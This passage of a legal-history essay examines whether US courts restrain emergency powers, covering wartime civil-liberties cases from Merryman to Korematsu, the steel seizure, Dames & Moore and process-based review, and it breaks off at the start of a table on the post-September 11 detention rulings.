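Cole (2003), in *Judging the Next Emergency*, concedes that courts have often failed people during a crisis, but argues that their rulings can restrain the government in the next one. Judges who revisit the subject later have more time and better evidence, and they must explain their decisions in writing. For example, the government imprisoned people for antiwar speeches during the First World War, but in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court protected even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. After September 11, the government did not bring back mass prosecutions for dissent. Changes in public opinion could also explain that restraint. Officials who cannot repeat an old abuse may also find a new one, such as detaining people under immigration law.

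Oren Gross worried that a court which approves an emergency measure will set a precedent for ordinary times. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross proposed that officials who believe they must break the law to prevent a disaster should do so openly and then ask the public to ratify what they did. A legislature might pass a law protecting them from liability, or a jury might refuse to convict them. If the public disapproves, they could face prosecution or removal from office. Gross intended this uncertainty to discourage officials from breaking the law unless they are convinced it is necessary.

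Tushnet reached a related conclusion in *Defending Korematsu?* (2003), whose title refers to the 1944 ruling that upheld the removal of Japanese Americans. He would rather have everyone recognise an emergency measure as outside the Constitution than have judges stretch the Constitution to fit it, because stretching it makes the measure seem normal. He also argued that societies learn from their wartime mistakes, so later governments seldom repeat the same one, though they can still make new ones.

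Both proposals depend on officials admitting what they have done. Posner notes that after September 11 the government kept much of its surveillance secret until others exposed it. The public that judges the officials may also be the frightened majority that wanted the measure, and it has little reason to punish them for harming other people.

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher, rejects the idea that emergencies call for action outside the law. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that legislatures, executives and judges share a duty to keep official power under legal control. When ordinary courts cannot handle secret evidence, he favors designing a body that can. Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, for instance, lets security-cleared lawyers challenge secret evidence on behalf of people who are not allowed to see it. Dyzenhaus considers "grey holes", where legal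 controls exist but are too weak to limit the government, worse than having no law at all, because they make arbitrary power look lawful.

Vermeule answered in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that grey holes are unavoidable, because much of the law that governs officials uses flexible terms such as "reasonable", which judges will apply more leniently in a crisis whatever anyone advises. This may well be correct as a prediction about judges, but it does not show that institutional design makes no difference. A lawyer who has seen the secret evidence can tell even a deferential judge where it is weak.

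The argument for deference returned to ordinary courts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Abiri and Guidi divide the American response into deference and resistance. In April 2020 a federal appeals court allowed Texas to apply its ban on nonessential surgery to most abortions, relying on a 1905 Supreme Court decision on compulsory smallpox vaccination. The court read that decision as replacing the normal constitutional tests with a much weaker one during an epidemic.

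Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck argued in *Coronavirus, Civil Liberties, and the Courts* (2020) that suspending normal review makes sense, if ever, only in a short crisis, and nobody knew how long the pandemic would last. They also thought suspension was unnecessary because courts already consider the urgency of the government's reasons when they apply the normal tests. A well-supported public health order would usually survive those tests, so a weaker test mainly protects measures with a poor justification or a hidden purpose. They added that normal review makes officials explain what a restriction is for and produce evidence that it works.

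This form of the strict view is unusually practical, and it does not assume that judges understand epidemics better than health officials do. But judges can also make mistakes under normal review. When the Supreme Court blocked California's ban on indoor worship in February 2021, Justice Elena Kagan dissented, objecting that the majority was overriding scientific experts in the middle of a pandemic.

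## Do courts rule against the government only once the danger has passed?

The Supreme Court ruled on worship in California while COVID-19 was killing thousands of Americans a week, timing that most lawyers would not have expected. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) report in *The Supreme Court During Crisis* that the legal profession overwhelmingly accepts the crisis thesis, the claim that in a crisis courts uphold restrictions they would strike down in peacetime. They also complain that its supporters rely mostly on a few famous decisions. Even those decisions fit the thesis imperfectly.

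If judges wait for the danger to pass, the government should win while a war is going badly and lose once it is over. The table gives the dates for eight cases from the Civil War and the two world wars. The lag is the time between the measure and the ruling, rounded to the nearest month.

| Case | Measure | Ruling | Lag in months | State of the war | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex parte Merryman* | Suspension of habeas corpus, April 27, 1861 | May 28, 1861 | 1 | Less than two months old | Prisoner |
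| *Ex parte Milligan* | Military trial, October 21, 1864 | April 3, 1866 | 17 | Over for about a year | Prisoner |
| *Schenck v. United States* | Espionage Act, June 15, 1917 | March 3, 1919 | 21 | Armistice almost four months earlier | Government |
| *Ex parte Quirin* | Order for a military trial, July 2, 1942 | July 31, 1942 | 1 | Eighth month of American involvement | Government |
| *Hirabayashi v. United States* | Curfew, March 24, 1942 | June 21, 1943 | 15 | A year after the Battle of Midway | Government |
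| *Korematsu v. United States* | Exclusion order, May 3, 1942 | December 18, 1944 | 31 | Heavy fighting, but far from the West Coast | Government |
| *Ex parte Endo* | Detention, from May 1942 | December 18, 1944 | 31 | The same day as *Korematsu* | Prisoner |
| *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* | Martial law in Hawaii, December 7, 1941 | February 25, 1946 | 51 | Japan had surrendered six months earlier | Prisoners |

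The government won four of these cases and lost four, and the wait was not consistently shorter or longer in the cases it won. It lost one case after one month and another after 51 months, and it won one after one month and another after 31.

### Merryman and Milligan

John Merryman's case is the only one in the table in which a judge ruled against a president at the height of the danger. In April 1861 a mob in Baltimore attacked Union troops on their way to defend Washington, and the mayor had the railroad bridges destroyed, which cut the capital off from the North. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, and soldiers arrested Merryman, a Maryland cavalryman, for allegedly burning bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney, sitting alone, ruled that only Congress could suspend the writ and ordered the general who held Merryman to bring him to court.

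Lincoln refused to comply. Stone (2003) recounts in *Civil Liberties in Wartime* that the guards at Fort McHenry would not let the marshal in to deliver the court's papers. Taney conceded that the army could overpower any force the marshal might raise, so he sent his written reasons to the president. On July 4, Lincoln told Congress that the Constitution did not say which branch could suspend the writ, and that he had acted out of public necessity whether or not his actions were "strictly legal". In 1863, Congress passed a law ratifying the suspensions. The army released Merryman after several weeks, and prosecutors charged him with treason but never tried him, because they knew no Maryland jury would convict.

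The ruling against Lincoln came quickly but changed almost nothing. He suspended the writ of habeas corpus eight times in all, once for the whole country. Estimates of how many civilians the army arrested range from 13,000 to 38,000.

The full Supreme Court was more cautious while the war lasted. In 1863 a military commission convicted Clement Vallandigham, a former Ohio congressman, over a speech against the war, and Lincoln banished him. Early the next year the Court held that it had no power to review the commission's verdict. Hyman, in *Milligan, Ex Parte*, counts this among the confrontations that the justices avoided until the war ended.

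Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana opponent of the war, was more successful. The army arrested him in October 1864 for conspiring to help the Confederacy, and a military commission sentenced him to hang on May 19, 1865. He petitioned a federal court nine days before he was due to hang. President Andrew Johnson commuted the sentence to life imprisonment, and in April 1866 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the army had to release Milligan.

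The justices in *Ex parte Milligan* disagreed about why the military trial was unlawful. Justice David Davis, writing for five of them, said that a military commission could not try a civilian in a state where the federal courts were open, and that Congress could not authorize such a trial. He acknowledged that during the rebellion "the temper of the times did not allow that calmness" which a purely legal question requires.

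In a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan*, written for himself and three other justices, Chief Justice Chase concluded that Congress could have authorised the military commission that tried Milligan but had not. Chase thought Congress was entitled to decide where the danger justified military trials, because open courts might still be unable to punish conspirators quickly enough, and in a civil war the judges might even sympathise with the rebels. But the 1863 law on habeas corpus required the release of a prisoner like Milligan if a grand jury met and ended its session without indicting him. A grand jury in Indianapolis had done so in January 1865.

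A judge could therefore have used Chase's argument to free Milligan from military custody while Confederate armies were still fighting, without ruling on the limits of Congress's power. Only the broader holding depended on the calm that Davis described. Part of the delay was also beyond the justices' control, since Milligan did not petition until a month after the main Confederate army had surrendered.

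Vallandigham's case is better evidence that the end of the war mattered, because he, like Milligan, was a civilian convicted by a military commission in a state with working courts. The comparison is imperfect because Vallandigham asked the Supreme Court to review the commission directly, whereas Milligan went to a lower court first, and because Chase replaced Taney as chief justice between the two cases.

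### Speech after the armistice

The speech cases of 1919 are evidence against the idea that judges become more willing to rule against the government once the fighting stops. Almost four months after the armistice, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Espionage Act conviction of Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official who had distributed leaflets against the draft. A week later it upheld the conviction of Eugene Debs, who had won nearly a million votes for president in 1912 and was facing ten years in prison for an antiwar speech. Several more defendants lost over the following year.

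The fear of communism that swept the country in 1919 may explain some of the later rulings, but the Court decided Schenck and Debs before the bombings that set off the worst of it. In those two cases, the justices were more likely judging wartime speech by what had seemed dangerous when the defendants spoke. They also had little law protecting dissent to rely on.

A few trial judges had been bolder during the fighting. In 1917 Learned Hand, a federal judge in New York, held that the Espionage Act covered only speakers who expressly urged others to break the law. Most courts rejected this reading. Stone writes that Congress passed the harsher Sedition Act of 1918 partly because it was angry at Hand and two like-minded judges. The Justice Department prosecuted more than 2,000 people for disloyal speech.

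The elected branches undid the damage from the World War I speech prosecutions sooner than the Supreme Court did. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in December 1920, and by 1923 the government had freed everyone convicted under the Espionage and Sedition Acts. The Court took another half century to overrule all of its decisions upholding those convictions.

### The Second World War

The saboteurs' case shows that the Court can move fast when it wants to. In June 1942 German submarines landed eight agents in New York and Florida with orders to blow up factories and railroads. Roosevelt set up a military commission to try them, and the justices returned from summer recess to hear the agents' challenge. They ruled for the government the day after argument ended. The army executed six of the men on August 8, and the Court published its full reasoning at the end of October.

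At least one of the six executed saboteurs had a claim to American citizenship. The justices distinguished Milligan, a civilian, from the saboteurs, who had come to fight for an enemy army. Teaching American History's *Ex parte Milligan* explains that the Court classed even an American among them as an "unlawful enemy combatant" under the laws of war. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court announced its decision before it had worked out its reasons, and the six had already been executed by the time it explained why the trial was lawful.

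The cases about Japanese Americans moved much more slowly. In February 1942 Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone from areas it designated. General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, imposed a curfew on people of Japanese ancestry and then removed them. Gordon Hirabayashi, a student in Seattle, deliberately broke the curfew and refused to report for removal. In June 1943 the Court unanimously upheld his curfew conviction, asking only whether officials had a rational basis for the curfew. The justices avoided ruling on the removal because his sentences for the two offenses ran concurrently, and Hirabayashi served three months.

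Fred Korematsu, a welder in Oakland, stayed behind when his family left. He told the FBI that he wanted to move to the Midwest with his girlfriend and live as "normal people", according to the National WWII Museum's *Korematsu v. United States*. A court convicted him in September 1942 and put him on probation, and the army sent him to a camp. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3 on December 18, 1944. Korematsu had argued that exclusion and detention were a single policy, because people expelled from their homes had to report to the army. The majority ruled only on exclusion and left detention to another case, as *Korematsu, Hirabayashi, and the Second Monster* recounts.

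Mitsuye Endo, a Californian in her early twenties, asked in July 1942 to be released from detention. The government conceded that she was loyal and offered to let her go if she kept away from the West Coast, but she refused and stayed in a camp so that her case could continue. On the day it ruled against Korematsu, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the government had no authority to detain a citizen whom it admitted was loyal. The Court based its decision on the limits of what the president and Congress had authorised, not on a constitutional right.

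The day before the Supreme Court ruled in Endo's case, the army announced that the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast would end on January 2, 1945. Vladeck's *When the Court (Almost) Closed the Camps* describes considerable evidence that the White House knew the ruling was coming. The announcement let the administration take credit for ending the policy before it lost in court. If the justices' plans did hasten the announcement, the Court changed what the executive did even before ruling. But by then many of the people the army had removed had spent over two years behind barbed wire.

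It is hard to say whether these rulings came during the danger or after it. The United States was still at war, and German armies had just attacked in Belgium. But Vladeck points out that an invasion of the West Coast, the threat that supposedly justified exclusion, stopped being a serious possibility after the American victory at Midway in June 1942, two and a half years before Korematsu lost.

The passage of time did not help Korematsu because the majority declined to use what it had learned since the army acted. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, refused to judge the army from "the calm perspective of hindsight". If judges ask only whether a measure looked reasonable to officials when they adopted it, they cannot use the better evidence that critics of deference often say later courts have.

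The governor of Hawaii declared martial law on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the army closed the civil courts and tried civilians itself. Military courts imprisoned Lloyd Duncan, a shipyard worker, for assaulting two Marine sentries, and Harry White, a stockbroker, for embezzlement unrelated to the war. In February 1946, 16 months after martial law ended, the Supreme Court held that the law governing the territory did not let the army replace the civil courts, and that both men were entitled to release.

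Stone lists the Hawaii case among rulings for liberty to show that the wartime Court deserves more credit, but the case's date supports the opposite argument. Two of his other examples, on compulsory flag salutes and a Mississippi sedition law, restrained state authorities, not the president. In 1943 the Court also stopped the government from taking away a Communist's citizenship, but the Soviet Union was then an American ally. The most persuasive example is *Hartzel v. United States* (1944). While the fighting continued, the Court threw out an Espionage Act conviction for pamphlets that attacked Roosevelt, the British and the Jews, on facts not very different from Schenck's.

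The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the crisis thesis. In these three wars, the Supreme Court sometimes ruled against the executive while the fighting continued, and it did so again during the Korean War when it ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. But in the eight cases above, it never stopped a major security measure while the danger that prompted it was still acute.

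### How Korematsu's conviction fell

The Court had upheld the exclusion relying on a report by DeWitt, which claimed, among other things, that people of Japanese ancestry had used illegal radio transmitters and signalled to enemy ships. The Justice Department, the Navy and the Federal Communications Commission all had information that contradicted the report.

Government lawyers argued over how much of this to tell the justices. An early draft of their brief contained a footnote warning that the report conflicted with "information in the possession of the Department of Justice". A revised version mentioned only a conflict with the department's "views", and the footnote in the final brief mentioned no conflict. At oral argument the solicitor general went further, assuring the Court that no official in a responsible position had ever disagreed with the government's account, as Katyal's essay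 *Trump v. Hawaii* describes.

Peter Irons, a legal historian, and Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher whom the government had interned as a young woman, found the suppressed documents, and Korematsu went back to court in 1983. Judge Marilyn Patel set aside his conviction that November. In *Court Reverses Korematsu Conviction*, Patel (1984) found that the government had knowingly withheld evidence on the critical question of military necessity. Two years later, in *Hirabayashi v. United States*, Voorhees (1986), a judge in Seattle, set aside Hirabayashi's conviction for failing to report. Congress apologised to the surviving internees in 1988 and paid them compensation.

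The procedure allowed Patel to correct errors of fact but not of law, so the Supreme Court's decision remained on the books. She also said that nobody could tell whether the missing evidence would have changed the outcome. A Washington Monthly review of Cliff Sloan's book *The Court at War* argues that it probably would not have, since Justices Black and Douglas were close to DeWitt and Justice Frankfurter considered himself a member of the president's "war team".

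The episode still weakens the argument for deference. Posner and Vermeule want judges to defer largely because the executive knows more. In 1944 the executive did know more, but its lawyers withheld evidence from the justices. A skeptical court could also have been deceived, but less easily. Justice Frank Murphy had not seen the suppressed evidence either, but he dissented, citing DeWitt's own statements about an "enemy race" and concluding that the exclusion was based on prejudice.

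The Supreme Court finally condemned its *Korematsu* decision in 2018, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, a case about entry restrictions. President Trump had restricted entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, after calling as a candidate for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". The restrictions rested on immigration law, not on a declared emergency, and the Court upheld them by five votes to four. It held that a court must accept such a policy if it could reasonably have a purpose other than religious hostility, and may not replace the president's predictions about security with its own.

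Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent compared the decision to *Korematsu*. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the comparison but also declared that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided", in a passage reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Did the Supreme Court just overrule the Korematsu decision*. Sotomayor replied that the repudiation was "laudable and long overdue" but did not make the new ruling acceptable, as WRAL's *Notorious Court Ruling on Japanese Internment Is Finally Tossed Out* reported.

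Katyal, who argued the case against the restrictions and lost, thinks the Court rejected the Korematsu decision while reviving its reasoning. He is right that Roberts condemned the decision's result without rejecting the method behind it. The condemnation covers the forcible relocation of citizens "solely and explicitly on the basis of race", and a future government is unlikely to be so explicit. But Katyal goes a little too far in saying the Court revived the reasoning, because foreigners abroad have no constitutional right to enter the country and the Court had deferred to the government on immigration for more than a century, whereas Korematsu was a citizen whom the army expelled from his own home.

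### What a late ruling is worth

Some scholars consider a late ruling like *Milligan* almost worthless as a check, because the justices took no risk and the next president can find a way around it. In 1942 Roosevelt's attorney general, Francis Biddle, assured him after the saboteurs' case that *Milligan* was "out of the way". An executive who expects a late ruling can also act before it comes. Biddle had opposed the exclusion of Japanese Americans, but he later wrote that he did not think constitutional objections had troubled Roosevelt. In Biddle's account, the Supreme Court would have to decide the question eventually, "and meanwhile—probably a long meanwhile—we must get on with the war."

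Like Cole, Stone thinks late rulings can restrain the government in the next crisis. He argues that presidents exploit unclear law but do not defy settled doctrine, even in wartime. On this view, courts should set firm rules during quiet periods. *Milligan* had some immediate effect. Johnson ordered an end to military trials of civilians in Southern areas with working courts, according to the introduction to one edition of *Ex parte Milligan*, although Congress then tried to reverse this. After September 11, lawyers for terrorism suspects cited *Milligan* in the litigation that led to *Boumediene v. Bush*.

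Hawaii is the clearest test of Stone's claim and counts against it. *Milligan* had been settled law for 75 years when the army began trying civilians there. The ruling protected civilians from military trial where the civilian courts were open, but in Hawaii the army had closed those courts. A trial court later found that they could have kept operating throughout. The precedent may have helped Duncan and White win in 1946, but it did not stop the army from trying them.

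Late rulings seem to work better against the open repetition of an old abuse. During the Vietnam War the government made no systematic effort to prosecute people for opposing the war, and Stone gives the courts part of the credit. He also notes that many of the protesters were children of the middle class, whom politicians could not so easily treat as outsiders. But as the Supreme Court narrowed the laws against Communists in the 1950s, the FBI had begun a secret program to disrupt dissident groups, which it later extended to the antiwar movement. The bureau compiled political files on more than half a million Americans, who could not challenge the program in court until they knew it existed.

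Bad precedents can also last. Courts almost never relied on *Korematsu* as authority, but *Requiem for Korematsu* (Dycus, 2019) reports that White House lawyers cited it in discussing racial profiling after September 11. By then Patel had vacated Korematsu's conviction and Congress had apologised for the internment, but the Supreme Court had not yet disowned the decision.

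## Do courts protect rights in a crisis, or only ask whether Congress agreed?

The Supreme Court ruled for Mitsuye Endo in 1944 because Congress and the president had not authorised her detention, and it did not decide whether they could have. Issacharoff and Pildes (2004), in *Between Civil Libertarianism and Executive Unilateralism*, argue that American courts have handled emergencies this way since the Civil War. In their account, judges ask whether the right institutions made the decision, and seldom define how much liberty people keep in a crisis or judge how serious the danger is. Courts generally uphold a measure that Congress and the president both endorsed, but a measure is vulnerable if the president acted alone or went further than Congress allowed.

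Process-based review asks whether Congress authorised a measure and leaves aside whether the measure violates a right. Issacharoff and Pildes think courts do defer, but to the two elected branches acting together, so their account satisfies neither side of the debate about deference. They offer it mainly as a description of what judges do, and admit that this kind of review may not produce the best balance between liberty and security.

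### How the theory sorts the cases

In the eight wartime cases, the government's wins and losses matched the position of Congress, not the state of the war. The government won four cases in which Congress had backed it. Congress had passed the Espionage Act, under which prosecutors convicted Schenck. Congress also ratified Roosevelt's West Coast order within about a month, before Hirabayashi and Korematsu disobeyed the army. In the saboteurs' case, the justices relied on a statute that authorised military commissions and declined to say whether Roosevelt could have created one without it.

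In the four cases the government lost, judges found that Congress had not authorised what the executive did. Only the *Milligan* majority also held that Congress could not have authorised it. Issacharoff and Pildes treat that holding as a false start. It caused an uproar, largely because it threatened Congress's plans to govern the defeated South through the army. In 1868 Congress took away the Supreme Court's jurisdiction over the appeal of William McCardle, a newspaper editor whom the army was holding for a military trial. The justices unanimously accepted this and said they could not inquire into Congress's motives.

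The theory fits all eight cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges decide what Congress has authorised. Congress had been paying for the camps for two years when Endo won, and the law governing Hawaii expressly mentioned martial law. A more deferential Court could have found authorisation in either. Issacharoff and Pildes concede that Chief Justice Chase's reading of the 1863 law in *Milligan* was perhaps strained. Judges who want to free a prisoner may read a statute narrowly so that they can cite a lack of authorisation. A fairer test of the theory is a case in which the executive admits that no statute covers its actions, as it did in 1952.

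### The steel seizure

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is the leading case on whether a president can seize private industry in an emergency. The dispute behind it began in late 1951, during the Korean War, when the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on new contracts. The union gave notice that it would strike when the existing ones expired on December 31. President Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal agency that could recommend terms but not impose them. The board's report did not produce a settlement, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952.

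A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The order, which FindLaw reprints with the justices' opinions, began by citing the emergency that Truman had declared in December 1950. It relied on the president's powers under "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and named no statute. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay and manage the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again 12 days later, but Congress took no action.

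Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such a crisis. Under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, Truman could have appointed a board of inquiry and then asked a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days, which would have given Congress time to act. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that a Republican Congress had passed this law over Truman's veto and that many considered it hostile to labor. An injunction would have kept the steelworkers on the job under their old contracts, while the seizure put pressure on the owners.

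Truman could also have ordered steel for the military under the Selective Service Act of 1948 and seized any plant that failed to deliver it. Or he could have condemned the mills, with payment, under the Defense Production Act. His lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". They also argued that the wage board had already delayed the strike by 99 days, longer than Taft–Hartley could have.

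The government's biggest problem was that Congress had considered this power five years earlier. While drafting the Taft–Hartley Act, it debated letting presidents seize plants to prevent dangerous strikes, and the House rejected the idea by more than three to one.

The courts moved quickly. A district judge ordered Sawyer to give up the mills on April 30, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12, and ruled against the government on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. The vote was 6–3, according to Annenberg Classroom.

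Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court, but the other five justices in the majority each wrote separately. They agreed that this seizure was unlawful but disagreed about whether a president could ever seize a plant without a statute.

| Justice | Main reason the seizure was unlawful | Could a president ever seize a plant without a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Taking property to settle a labor dispute is lawmaking, which belongs to Congress | No |
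| Douglas | The government must pay for what it takes, and only Congress can raise the money | No, unless Congress approved the seizure afterward |
| Frankfurter | Congress had considered this power in 1947 and deliberately withheld it | Left open, including for a brief seizure while Congress decided |
| Jackson | Congress had provided other methods, which were inconsistent with this one | Perhaps, if Congress had been silent |
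| Burton | Congress had prescribed other procedures and kept the decision to seize for itself | Left open for an invasion or a total war |
| Clark | A president must follow the procedures that Congress has laid down | Yes, in a grave emergency for which Congress had laid down none |

Chief Justice Fred Vinson and two other dissenters thought the military and economic emergencies justified the seizure, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Seven of the nine justices therefore either accepted that a president might sometimes seize property without a statute or refused to rule it out. The decision is less protective than its reputation suggests. It clearly covers a president who ignores procedures that Congress has provided, but it applies much less clearly to an industry whose seizure Congress has never considered.

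The owners did not win a right to keep their mills either. Black wrote that Congress could undoubtedly authorise the government to take private property for public use, and Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 that had let the executive seize plants or transport, always within limits. The majority deferred to Truman on whether there was a crisis but gave him no deference on what he could do about it. Justice William Douglas accepted that the emergency was serious but wrote that it "did not create power".

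Truman returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers went on strike. On June 10 he asked Congress for the power to seize the mills again, but Congress did not grant it. The government had warned the courts that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation. The strike was costly and lasted more than seven weeks, but American forces in Korea went on fighting. The executive had apparently overstated the danger, even though it had far better information than the judges.

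### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson wrote the most influential opinion in the case. He had been Roosevelt's attorney general in 1941, when the government seized a strikebound aircraft plant in California, and Truman's lawyers cited that seizure as a precedent. Jackson answered that the cases were different and that he would not, in any event, let his "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge. He argued that a president's powers rise and fall with the position of Congress, and he sorted them into three categories.

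1. Congress has authorised the measure, expressly or by implication. The president then has all the powers of the office plus any that Congress can delegate, and a court that strikes the measure down is usually saying that the whole federal government lacks the power. The 1942 curfew on Japanese Americans belongs here.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on the powers of the office alone, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have some authority. His example was Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus before Congress ratified it.
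3. The measure conflicts with what Congress wants, whether Congress has said so or only implied it. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the measure only if the subject is beyond Congress's control. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

Jackson admitted that his scheme was oversimplified. He expected disputes in the twilight zone, where Congress has been silent, to depend more on events than on legal theory, so the scheme predicts little about them. Silence can also be hard to tell from refusal. No statute forbade Truman to seize a steel mill. Jackson inferred the prohibition from the alternatives that Congress had provided, and a judge who drew the opposite inference could have placed the seizure in the twilight zone.

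Jackson insisted on a role for Congress because of what had happened in Europe. Germany's constitution after the First World War let its president suspend rights without parliament's agreement, and governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. In France and Britain, parliaments had kept control of emergency powers. Jackson concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only if somebody other than the executive controls them. But he had "no illusion" that a court could keep power with Congress if Congress did not use it wisely and in time.

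### When silence counts as approval

Congress's silence had not helped Truman, but it helped Ronald Reagan in a case that arose from the hostage crisis of 1979. President Carter had declared an emergency during the crisis and frozen Iranian assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American company, claimed that Iran owed it about $3.4 million for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. It sued in California and obtained court orders holding Iranian banks' property as security for payment.

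In January 1981 Iran released the hostages under an agreement that required the United States to end lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. Carter cancelled the orders against Iranian property and directed that the frozen assets go to Iran. In February Reagan suspended the claims. Dames & Moore sued the government, arguing that neither president had the power to do this.

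In the Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), Justice William Rehnquist found the transfer of assets easy to uphold. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president "nullify" rights in foreign property and compel its transfer, so Carter's action was in Jackson's highest category. The suspension of claims was much harder to uphold, because Rehnquist concluded that IEEPA did not authorise it and that an 1868 law about Americans imprisoned abroad probably did not either.

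The Court upheld the suspension anyway. Rehnquist reasoned that Congress cannot foresee every crisis, so its failure to authorise a measure does not imply that it disapproves, especially in foreign affairs. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against other countries, including at least ten times since 1952. Congress had set up a commission to distribute the proceeds and repeatedly adjusted the system without questioning the practice. It had also held hearings on the Iranian agreement but had not passed even a resolution against it.

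The decision in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* is defensible on its facts. Congress had rejected industrial seizures in 1947, but it had spent three decades helping presidents settle claims. A ruling for the company would also have put the United States in breach of the agreement with Iran that freed the hostages. Rehnquist stressed that the holding was narrow.

The reasoning is more troubling than the result. If a court can infer approval from the "general tenor" of two related statutes when neither authorises the measure, a president needs much less from Congress than the theory seems to require. Harold Koh, a law professor whom Issacharoff and Pildes quote, argued that Rehnquist had inverted *Youngstown* by treating the lack of approval as consent in 1981, when the justices had treated it as disapproval in 1952. Koh thought this would teach presidents to act first and look for "congressional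 blank checks" afterward.

Congress's silence has been even weaker evidence of consent since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), because it may mean that Congress approves of a measure or only that it lacks the votes to override a veto.

### How much protection does Congress's agreement give?

Koh's criticism applies beyond *Dames & Moore*. Congress usually writes emergency statutes in general terms because it cannot know what the next crisis will require, which gives judges wide latitude to decide whether a measure is close enough to what Congress approved. A week after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. A federal judge in New York soon read this as permission to hold an American citizen without trial, though few legislators can have intended that.

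Old laws cause a related problem. In 2001 the Bush administration planned military trials under provisions that the Court had interpreted in the saboteurs' case and Congress had last re-enacted in 1950. Issacharoff and Pildes ask whether courts should accept such an old endorsement or require a new one. They do not settle the question, which matters because a president with half a century of broad statutes to choose from can nearly always find one to cite.

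Issacharoff and Pildes mainly reply that even a fictional endorsement can be healthy. When courts insist that authority comes from Congress, Congress can take it back, which it could not do if courts accepted that presidents have emergency powers of their own. They also suggest that judges might treat a majority vote in both chambers as a rejection of the president's measure, even when a veto stands. The 2019 votes against the border emergency were such a case. But the suggestion helps only when the president has no statute to rely on, because a failed attempt to withdraw a power that Congress has granted by law leaves the law in force.

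Congress is also less passive than critics assume. It passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 11 attacks, but refused to make the act's temporary provisions permanent and later blocked money for a data-mining program unless the Pentagon reported on its effects on civil liberties. Bipartisan opposition stopped a proposed second Patriot Act before the administration introduced it. The president's party controlled both chambers at the time. Requiring a president to ask Congress therefore gives opponents a real chance to object in public, and Truman's failure to get a seizure law in 1952 suggests that Congress sometimes refuses.

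Judges can also decide fairly quickly whether Congress authorized an action, since they don't need secret intelligence to read a statute. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court heard argument on June 24, 1981, and ruled eight days later. But courts must be willing to move quickly, and Mitsuye Endo waited more than two years for the same kind of ruling.

How closely judges read the statute matters at least as much. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court majority refused to read IEEPA's general language as authorising tariffs, and the official summary of the ruling describes *Dames & Moore* as "exceedingly narrow". Asking whether Congress agreed can restrain a president severely or hardly at all, depending on how clear an authorisation judges demand.

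Process-based review, however strictly judges apply it, gives no protection when both branches agree on an injustice. Issacharoff and Pildes acknowledge that the removal of Japanese Americans is a powerful counterexample to the idea that Congress's agreement is enough. Tyler's *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* (2023) finds that the Court has regularly let the political branches manage emergencies in ways that people would regard as flouting the Constitution in peacetime. The people an emergency measure harms often have the least influence in Congress, so requiring its agreement may do little to protect them. In his *Korematsu* dissent, Jackson warned that a ruling upholding the exclusion would lie around "like a loaded weapon" for later governments to use.

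Issacharoff and Pildes answer that enforcing rights against both Congress and the president also has drawbacks, and they point to the backlash against *Milligan*. They wrote before the Supreme Court ruled on the detentions that followed September 11. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court struck down a restriction on habeas corpus that Congress had passed and the president had signed, a result their theory would not have predicted.

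## What did the detention rulings after September 11 change in practice?

*Boumediene* was the last of four Supreme Court rulings against the Bush administration's treatment of suspected terrorists, all issued while American troops were fighting in Afghanistan. Critics of deference cite these cases more than any others. What happened to the prisoners afterwards is also well documented, so the cases are a good test of whether winning in court helps them.

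The government based the detentions mainly on the law authorising force that Congress passed a week after the attacks, and on the president's powers as commander in chief. It relied little on the emergency Bush had declared on September 14. Bush called the prisoners "enemy combatants", a term with no settled legal meaning, and claimed he could hold them indefinitely without charge. Scheppele reports in *The New Judicial Deference* that government lawyers chose the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, on land leased from Cuba, because they thought American courts were unlikely to hear cases from there.

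| Case | Question | Vote | Holding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, June 2004 | Can the president hold a citizen as an enemy combatant without a hearing? | 6–3 | No, although Congress had authorised the detention itself | The government sent Hamdi to Saudi Arabia before any hearing |
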